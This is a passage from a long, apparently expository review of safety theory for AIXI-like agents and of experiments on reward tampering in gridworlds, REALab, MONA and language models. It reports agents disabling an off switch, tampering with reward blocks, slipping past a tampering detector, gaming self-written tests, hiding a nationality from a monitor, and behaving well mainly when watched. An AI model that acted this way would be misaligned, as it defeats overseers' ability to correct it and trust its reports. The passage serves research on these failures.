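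Bengio was already working on a related idea. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he proposed that an AI reject any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. He hoped to approximate the Bayesian posterior with a neural network trained to generate hypotheses. False hypotheses would only make the AI overly cautious. The serious danger is that the network might miss a true hypothesis, because sampling from it would rarely reveal the omission.

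Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this into a bound by reusing the imitator's top set for theories about the world. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{theories in top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory}).$$

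A guardrail can then block any action for which the right-hand side is too high. The reasoning is the same as for the imitator, except that the cautious estimate is now the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of an action.

The guardrail was tested on a slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 possible theories of how the levers give rewards, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. If the theories have equal priors, a 99% guarantee requires α to be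 below about 0.00001, at the cautious end of this range. The test therefore shows the loss of reward from the guarantee more clearly than any practical advantage.

It also shows that limiting the risk of each action is not enough. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 steps would be 93%. For larger problems, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

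The work continues at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. It has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Cohen co-wrote, describes how to train such a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The training data keep claims separate from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, not that the product is safe.

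In this design, the guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much. Because the guardrail uses the predictor's own probability rather than the highest probability given by any plausible theory, the 2024 bound on the true risk does not apply. The new theorem instead limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It covers harm from goals hidden in the predictor, but not from ordinary errors or misuse. It also measures harm by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

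The theorem also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. The argument is that serious harm would require coordinated errors on many questions, and training doesn't directly reward such errors. But a single hidden goal could produce all of them, and if Christiano's argument about the universal prior holds, programs with such goals might be short. How rare dangerous predictors are therefore depends on how often training produces networks containing such programs, which nobody has measured.

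## What the theory cannot represent or guarantee

A Bayesian agent that does not force itself to explore relies on its prior to predict the results of actions it never tries. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine alters the error bounds only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that no such result holds for an agent that acts.

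### A prior that ties AIXI to any policy

Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The prior still gives positive weight to every computable environment. If ε is 0.1, the rescaled weights are 0.91 for ν and 0.09 for ξ. The two make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so its observations don't change these weights. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values departing at no more than 0.09. It therefore follows π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so. If π predicts one bit in three correctly and each correct prediction earns 1, AIXI keeps following π and earns an average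 of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent that pulls the safe left lever forever was a simple example, and the theorem extends the problem to every computable policy. ξ′ gives every sequence at least a twentieth of the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is at most 4.3 bits greater. Two versions of AIXI can therefore predict almost equally well but behave completely differently.

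Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural universal machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short program to translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine. It also fails to exclude dogmatic priors for simple policies such as doing nothing, because those priors take few extra bits to define. Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the Bayes mixture, so choosing such a class does not avoid the problem either.

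### Standards that no longer single out AIXI

Hutter showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Wherever two policies choose different actions, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's choice and 0 forever for the second's.

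AIXI also has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This holds only if the test and the agent use the same prior. A different universal prior can give 99.9% of its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action gives reward 0 forever and any other first action gives reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001. Under another prior, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Asymptotic optimality remained as a standard after these results, but AIXI fails it, and other agents meet it only through dangerous exploration.

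A safety claim about "any reasonable prior" therefore needs a definition of "reasonable", and positive weight on every computable environment is not enough. For example, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would never try the delusion box if it had a dogmatic prior in favour of honest work that gave a reward above ε. The definition of AIXI alone therefore implies neither danger nor safety. But designers could hardly use a dogmatic prior as a safety device. They would have to write the safe policy as a program, and the theorem stops applying once the agent expects a reward below ε, as it might when people are about to switch it off.

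Results in which the prior appears as a number in the bound are more robust to the choice of prior. The precedent theorem for the pessimistic agent holds for every prior that includes the true world, and a bad prior only weakens the bound. Its proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior, a copy of the world that gives zero reward after a certain event. But the pessimistic agent, unlike AIXI, has a mentor who can take the unfamiliar action and show that nothing terrible happens.

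### Worlds that contain the agent

No computable model can contain AIXI, so none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that includes it. AIXI treats itself as outside the world, like a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen.

The difficulty also arises when two Bayesian agents play each other. Each needs a prior that includes the other's actual policy, which depends on the other's prior. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. It is easy to solve for very small classes of policies. For example, each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might consider only policies of the form "cooperate until step t, or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any belief about these policies then has the same form. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, puts the best reply outside the class.

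*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the grain of truth problem for a class that contains all computable policies. It lets programs consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program in the question may itself consult the oracle. A program could therefore ask whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false. Answering at random when the probability is exactly p avoids this contradiction. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so a random answer is allowed.

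With such an oracle, the class of things a Bayesian agent can consider includes the agent's own mixture and its best policy. The oracle is not computable, but a program can approach one by drafting answers to a growing list of questions, checking them for consistency, and revising earlier answers when it cannot continue. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when.

A Bayesian agent can still play badly when its hypotheses include the other player. In matching pennies, the first player wins when the two coins show the same side, and the second wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues describe a first player who repeats heads, heads, tails, and a second who always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always playing heads. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. If both have dogmatic priors, neither ever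 tries the better strategy. Thompson sampling solves this problem. Players who use it come arbitrarily close to playing best replies to each other, but they risk falling into traps.

### Predicting one's own actions

A simpler approach is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that each hypothesis has to predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, named the resulting agent joint AIXI and examined it in an environment whose only rule is that the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. They proved that for some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The standard mixture learns the rule because the rule alone is one of its hypotheses.

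Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 fixes the failure in every deterministic environment, so the missing probability must have gone to programs that stop producing output rather than to predictions of the wrong reward. If one interprets missing probability as death, the agent keeps returning to the belief that it may be about to die, even in a world with no dangers.

The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so it does not show that joint AIXI fails. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. It is an open question whether rescaling also works in environments with randomness. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which is easier to approximate than AIXI itself. Their main reservation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own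 ability to compute.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, bases a full theory on self-prediction. Its hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations, so the agent is uncertain about its own policy too. One version uses reflective oracles, which may reassign the probability of programs that never answer. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture, an average over programs that can consult the oracle. The new oracle doesn't reassign that probability, but it requires all agents to share one prior and limits them to planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

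In this theory, an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9 values cooperation at 0.54 and defection at 0.28, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting.

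Cooperation between copies can be bad for people. Cohen expected that advanced agents assigned to guard one another would join forces instead, which would require mutual trust. Agents that reason from their similarity would have a basis for this trust without communicating.

Self-prediction can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. An agent may treat merely departing from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. Meulemans and his co-authors prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. They leave open how an embedded agent could safely modify itself. Their agents must also all use the same oracle, which in effect determines in advance how their predictions about one another fit together.

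### When every hypothesis is slightly wrong

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the imitator both divide by the prior weight of the truth. If that weight is zero, the bounds are empty. A weaker bound survives if some hypothesis is close to the truth. Suppose the agent has a world-model μ′, and the true world never makes an observation more than 1 + d times as probable as μ′ does. Over t steps the probabilities of whole histories can then differ by a factor of at most (1 + d)ᵗ, and the proof of the precedent theorem gives

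$$P[\text{the agent is first to cause }E\text{ within }t\text{ steps}]\;\le\;(1+d)^t\,\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu')} .$$

In the earlier example, β was 0.9999999 and the chance of failure was at most 1%. If the model can be off by 0.1% per step, that bound rises to 2.7% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after about 4,600, so the guarantee no longer covers the agent's whole life. The agent won't necessarily fail at that point, because a slightly wrong model can keep its weight if the other models are worse.

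The imitator does better because it updates its beliefs only when the demonstrator acts, so the factor grows with the number of questions rather than steps. In the restaurant problem, 487 answers with an error of up to 1% each would multiply the chance of losing the approximate model by about 127, but that chance would still be below one in a million.

Keeping an approximate model in the top set protects people only to the extent that the model is accurate. The imitator's strongest guarantee applies to actions the demonstrator would never take. If the best available model of a payments clerk assigns a fraudulent transfer a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the imitator may make the transfer unaided with up to that probability at each step. Over a million steps, the chance of at least one fraudulent transfer could reach 63%.

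Errors that all the models share are worse, because the imitator asks for help only when its models disagree. Suppose the clerk never pays invoices on public holidays, and no model in the top set includes this rule. On the first holiday the models agree, and the imitator pays without asking. Mentee and the pessimistic agent have a similar weakness, since they use their own hypotheses about the world and the mentor to decide when to defer. The proofs that these two agents eventually match the mentor no longer apply either, because the proofs require the agent's predictions to converge to the truth.

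Imprecise probability uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, which allows reasoning without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Wyeth and Hutter use its mathematics in their work on utility functions, but note that convergence guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

### Programs that can run

Some of the safety theorems cover working programs, but none cover approximations of universal agents. Q-learning is safely interruptible under its usual conditions, and the imitator's theorems hold exactly in the restaurant problem because a computer can evaluate every model there.

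The best-known early approximation is Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. It replaced the class of all programs with models that use only a limited number of recent inputs, and it estimated the value of plans by sampling possible futures. It learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. This sampling suits an agent that maximizes expected reward, because rare possibilities usually contribute little to an average. Sampling hypotheses would undermine the precedent theorem, because the theorem depends on improbable hypotheses. In the example above, the copy of the world that protects against E starts with a weight of one in 100,000. An agent that kept 1,000 hypotheses drawn at random from its prior would have about a 1% chance of including it.

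In 2024 a DeepMind team that included Hutter trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to teach them to predict as Solomonoff's mixture does. Such a network produces one blended prediction, but the imitator and the pessimistic agent need the separate hypotheses behind it to find the lowest probability or the worst outcome among them. Meulemans and his co-authors also regard training networks to reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior as an open problem. They expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth.

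Kim and Lee's model-free agent is closer in form to practical reinforcement learning, but the proof that it is near-optimal still requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards. That distribution depends on the agent's policy, which in turn depends on those same hypotheses. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition, so their theorem does not show that the computable approximation they also tested is near-optimal.

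The precedent theorem cannot apply to this agent, because the agent has no world-models from which to take the worst case. Its constant rate of random exploration is also dangerous wherever there are traps. If the agent explores on 1% of steps and one of its two actions is always fatal, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, even if it has predicted correctly from the start that the action brings no reward.

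## Experiments in small worlds and evidence from language models

Researchers have also put ordinary learning programs, which the theorems about ideal agents do not cover, in situations where they could corrupt their reward. These experiments show whether a program tampers with its reward, but tampering can have different causes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent that forms a hypothesis about where its reward comes from and then tests it. A much simpler program may stumble on a fault in its reward and repeat what it had just done, without representing the source of its reward.

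### A planner in a maze

Aslanides put an AIXIjs agent in a maze with a self-modification square. The agent is a close relative of AIXI because it plans with a Bayes mixture. A dispenser in his mazes gives a reward of 100, while the square sets every later reward to about 10¹⁶. The agent headed for the square without ever having tried it, so its world-models must already have predicted the effect. The demonstration therefore confirms that a planner will take an enormous reward it foresees, but not that an agent would work out for itself that such a reward exists.

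Aslanides also tested knowledge-seeking agents, which Ring and Orseau had recommended because they would not stay in a delusion box. Two of his three versions seek observations they consider improbable. When he put a source of random noise beside their starting square, they stopped exploring and watched it for the rest of the run. The third version seeks changes in its own beliefs about the world. The noise didn't change those beliefs, so the agent kept exploring. A knowledge-seeking agent can therefore fall into an equivalent of wireheading if its designers measure knowledge badly.

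Another of Aslanides's results shows how hard it is to test the theory with a program. In one maze, the two noise-seeking agents earned more reward than the reward-seeking Bayesian agent, because the dispenser gave reward at random and was the only source of noise. Aslanides expected the reward-seeker to do best and could not explain the result. However, the theory guarantees only the best average over all the mazes in the agent's prior, and only if the agent plans perfectly. He used a single maze, and the agents looked six steps ahead by sampling possible futures, so their scores, good or bad, are little evidence about the ideal agent.

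### Gridworlds with a hidden score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small environments for testing learning agents, each on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. The agent sees a reward. The experimenters also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they really want. In five of the environments the two differ:

| Environment | How the agent can go wrong | What the hidden score measures |
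|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Step back and forth over one arrow | Progress around the track |
| Tomato watering | Wear a bucket that makes every plant look watered | Plants that really are watered |
| Absent supervisor | Cross a forbidden tile when nobody is watching | The reward, with the 30-point penalty for crossing always applied |
| Off switch | Press a button that disables interruptions | The reward in episodes without an interruption |
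| Side effects | Push a box into a corner on the way to the goal | The reward, minus 10 for a box in a corner |

In most of the gridworlds, the agent gets 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. In the off-switch environment, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds. An agent that leaves the button alone earns 42 if it isn't interrupted. Half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps, and it earns about −100. It therefore averages about −29, while an agent that presses the button always earns 38.

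Leike and his co-authors trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C adjusts its policy directly from the results of its own actions, and Rainbow is a form of Q-learning with a neural network. In the boat race, tomato, supervisor and side-effects environments, both agents learned behavior that earned high reward but a poor hidden score.

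The tomato result is what Ring and Orseau predicted for a reward-seeker with a delusion box. But these agents try random moves, and the environment resets after every episode, so they were bound to walk into the bucket eventually and could do so without risk. They also had no information about the real goal. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees, and is not a sprinkler that waters all the plants. Any program that maximized the visible reward well enough had to fail these tests, so the failures mainly confirm that the training worked.

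The off-switch results are more informative, because there were theoretical reasons to expect the two agents to differ. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong proved for Q-learning, although their proof doesn't cover neural networks. Rainbow's indifference depended on an implementation detail. When an interruption replaced its proposed move, it had to learn from the move actually made.

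In another environment, the same indifference was harmful. An agent on its way to a gold coin with a reward of 50 can drink a flask of whisky for an extra reward of 5, after which nine out of ten of its moves are random exploration. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning does not account for the random moves that follow, just as it does not account for interruptions. When the researchers replaced the Q-learning update with Sarsa's, the agent avoided the flask.

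### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. In its three-dimensional world, the reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor. The program that supplies the feedback moves one block to set the correct distance, which the agent then reads. The agent can also push the blocks or carry them away. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading.

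In one task, the agent collects apples worth 1 each and can then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the blocks, carried them about and ignored the apples. Another agent learned by copying a demonstrator, whose actions also reached it through the blocks. It could in principle have fixed the blocks in place to make the demonstrator look easier to copy, but it left the blocks alone and gathered apples.

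A third agent chose each action to win immediate approval from a supervisor, who judged the action's long-term value. It collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked the block up. It tampered when an opportunity arose but did not plan ahead to reach one. This fits Cohen's expectation that agents with short horizons have less reason to seek control, but also shows that a short horizon does not prevent tampering when the means are within reach.

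Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, added a version of decoupled feedback, in which an agent learns about something other than what it is currently doing. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for pushing a block, and pushing the block adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next:

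| What the agent does | Feedback if it asks about the apple | Feedback if it asks about pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Collects an apple | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes the block | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary approval-seeking agent asks for approval only of the action it is taking, so it receives 1 for the apple and 10 for pushing the block, and it learns to push the block. With decoupled approval, the apple scores 1 more than the block in both rows.

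The proof for the policy-gradient version follows the same reasoning. After asking about action k in state s, the agent changes its policy parameters θ in proportion to the feedback multiplied by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. If δ is the true approval and c is the amount that tampering adds, the average change is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

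The two expectations at the end separate because the agent draws k independently of the action it carries out. The last one is always zero because the action probabilities must continue to add up to 1. Tampering therefore does not affect the average direction of learning.

The proof requires the tampering to add the same amount to every answer, whatever the agent asks about. Knocking a block does this, but manipulating a person may not. If an agent persuades its supervisor that pushing blocks is a good idea, only the answers about pushing blocks change, and the proof no longer applies.

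Uesato and colleagues trained each agent until its behaviour settled, usually in two separate runs. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10. The table also includes an agent that received its reward through a secure channel.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
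| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents moved them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from the switch to short-sighted approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A person would have to judge the long-term value of each action without such training.

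The detector was another neural network, which penalized the agent and ended the episode when it recognized tampering. It caught all tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This result shows a risk in the common remedy of penalizing each known form of cheating, since training can then lead the agent to forms that the penalty misses.

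These results still do not settle the disagreement between Cohen and Turner. Turner argues that training only strengthens behaviour the agent has already tried. An agent that explores among apples and blocks will knock a block by accident, and training can then strengthen that behaviour even if the agent has no hypothesis about where reward comes from. Kumar and his co-authors note that such accidents are more likely when the feedback mechanism is close to the things the agent needs for its task. The experimenters chose where to put the blocks, so the 78% tampering rate applies to this layout and is not an estimate for other systems.

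Uesato and his co-authors also found that the feedback alone does not determine what an agent pursues. Their Q-learning version corrects for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, the agent received the same kind of feedback but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, and in a small example it settled on tampering. The theorems about AIXI and its relatives start by stating what the agent maximizes, but researchers studying a trained network first have to find out what it maximizes, if anything.

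### Short-sighted training for language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar and his colleagues at Google DeepMind applied short-sighted approval to language models. The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful an action will be later, and the overseer must give it without waiting for the outcome.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash did a programming task in two steps. It first wrote tests for a program that a user had described, and was rewarded if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Over ten training runs of each kind, MONA led to lower measured reward but much better real performance.

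In another task, the model processed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality, which helped predict the outcome of the loan. Under ordinary training, the model learned to record the nationality in a hidden form and use it in the final decision. The third task was a gridworld where the agent was supposed to score by delivering one block, but could obstruct a camera and score twice. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in all three tasks.

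The programming task comes closest to reward tampering, because the model's first answer becomes part of the process that grades its second. Even there, the model followed the rules as written and used only the access the researchers had given it. The exploit was one step away from the intended task. The camera gridworld used simple agents, and for some of the results the researchers computed the policy by value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy in a world with known rules. This checks whether the incentive predicted by the causal diagram is present, but not whether an agent would discover the camera's role.

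Farquhar and his co-authors found that the cheating can return if approval depends on observed outcomes, because later success then influences the judgment of earlier steps. They also note that MONA removes only the incentive to cheat that training creates, so a model that acquired the tendency in some other way might keep it. MONA prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and his co-authors do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the likely loss of performance.

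### Language models in the gridworlds

Researchers have usually found cheating by the most capable language models only after training, in systems that outsiders cannot retrain. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) therefore turned the gridworlds into text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. The models received a grid of letters and symbols, their own identity and the possible moves, but the prompt did not explain what earned a reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, half the original limit. The table gives the average visible reward, then the average hidden score.

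| Model | Absent supervisor | Boat race | Tomato watering | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 | −46.6 / −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 | −33.4 / −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 | −8.9 / 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models game their rewards without any training on the task. Their results only partly support this. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini's visible reward was nearly four times its hidden score, as expected if it used the bucket. In the boat race, though, every model's hidden score was higher than its visible reward. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth over one arrow, but it earned far less reward this way than Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps.

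In the supervisor tests, an agent that always crosses the forbidden tile is penalized in about half the episodes and averages roughly 30. An agent that exploits the supervisor's absence crosses only when the supervisor is away, and averages more than 41. All four models scored below 30, and Çağatan and Zhao report that they took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. The models therefore failed by ignoring the supervisor rather than by exploiting the supervisor's absence.

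Good scores can also mislead. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had nearly the best possible hidden score in the off-switch environment because it left the button alone. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, and a model that understood the tile might have behaved worse. After the tile shut Qwen down, Qwen concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

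Part of the problem was that the models did not know the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They argue that unclear instructions are not the main cause, because the Thinking model did even better without instructions. That result shows that a more capable model can guess the task, but the weaker model's 31-point gain suggests that much of its failure came from not knowing what to do.

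### What training added

Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward to test the effect of the reward itself. Before this training, the models scored near the bottom in every environment tested and had no comparable gap between the two scores, so the later gap came from the training.

In the boat race, the trained models settled on stepping back and forth over one arrow. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. The loop earns no more reward than completing laps. Each arrow is worth 3 and each step subtracts 1, so stepping over an arrow and back earns 1 every two steps, or 25 in 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned almost exactly 25 by completing laps. An agent that cared only about reward would therefore have been indifferent between the loop and the laps. The trained models repeated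 the loop because they found it first, much as the silent teachers in the experiment on KL regularization settled into a simple pattern.

Training had a more worrying effect in the supervisor environment, where the 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. It could average 40 only by usually going around the tile when the supervisor was present and crossing it when the supervisor was absent. The successful 7-billion-parameter runs reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which is consistent with crossing the tile every time. The larger model had apparently learned to behave well mainly when watched, although its training had not finished. Such behaviour is why Cohen and his co-authors distrust safety tests of advanced agents. However, the model did not have to reason about being tested, because the grid showed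 whether the supervisor was there and the model could learn from the penalty to act differently in each case.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration: a competent model quickly finds a behaviour that earns reward and never samples the alternatives. They tried giving credit for individual steps, telling the model to consider unexplored areas, and showing it ten past steps instead of two. None of these changed the final behaviour. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the cheating, and a larger one made the model write nonsense.

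According to this explanation, the trained language models cheated because they stopped investigating too soon, whereas the agent with the camera and the magic box tampers because it investigates. Better exploration might therefore reduce the models' cheating but also make them more like the agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne fear.

One result resembles a prediction from the theory. In a gridworld where the agent must cross an island without touching the water, most of the smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, which ends the episode. The agent loses one point per step, so it loses fewer points by dying early than by searching for the goal for a long time and failing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had shown that AIXI would choose death for the same reason if all its rewards were negative. The models, however, seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and training strengthened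 the mistake because episodes that ended early lost fewer points.

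## The influence on DeepMind's safety research

DeepMind researchers developed the gridworlds, REALab, and MONA, and several of those who worked on the gridworlds and REALab had already worked on AIXI. This overlap does not prove that the theory shaped DeepMind's safety research, because people can change subject when they change jobs, and two groups can have the same idea independently. Better evidence comes from later work that cites the theory or shares its authors, and from researchers' explanations of why they kept some ideas and dropped others.

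### From Lugano and Canberra to London

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote his doctorate at IDSIA with Hutter as his supervisor. Hutter was the research advisor and Schmidhuber the co-advisor, according to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the thesis defence. (A later notice, USI's *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023), links the degree with Schmidhuber instead.)

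Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly about AIXI and the measure of intelligence that he and Hutter derived from it. The last chapter discusses whether and how people could build superintelligent machines, and ends with a short section on whether they should. Legg argued there that people should prepare for intelligent machines before such machines seem close, because ethical thinking usually lags behind technology. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, because by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals in many environments. That definition comes from his work with Hutter, so the theory contributed to his case for taking safety seriously.

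For work on safety itself, however, Legg referred his readers to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and to the writings of its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He knew of one doctoral student, Nick Hay, who was examining whether AIXI could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines. Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box appeared three years later. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, was therefore worried about advanced AI before Hutter's group had a safety theory.

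Jan Leike came to AIXI in about 2012, while he was studying for a master's degree and working on software verification. In *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, he explained that nobody knew then how developers would build general AI, so he wanted to work on something that did not depend on the method. After his doctorate with Hutter, he spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined DeepMind. Its technical safety team was so small that all three founders interviewed him, according to *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin, 2018).

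Leike stayed for four years (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). He became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, as Wiblin noted in a second interview, and later moved to Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team (MATS, *Jan Leike*).

Tom Everitt also wrote his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), under Hutter. In a biography for a talk, Everitt (2022) described it as the first doctoral thesis entirely about the safety of general AI. By then he led a small DeepMind team working on causal approaches to the subject. Laurent Orseau, whom Legg thanked in his thesis, was at DeepMind when he and Armstrong published their work on interruptions in 2016, and was still there ten years later.

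Hutter joined DeepMind in 2019, after it had published the gridworlds and its agenda for learned rewards, so his move cannot explain those documents. Not everyone who moved to DeepMind continued to work on safety. Tor Lattimore, Hutter's co-author on asymptotic optimality, worked there mainly on the theory of bandits. Hutter's 2020 papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, cover both the pessimistic agent and a learning algorithm called a gated linear network.

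### Ideas that carried over

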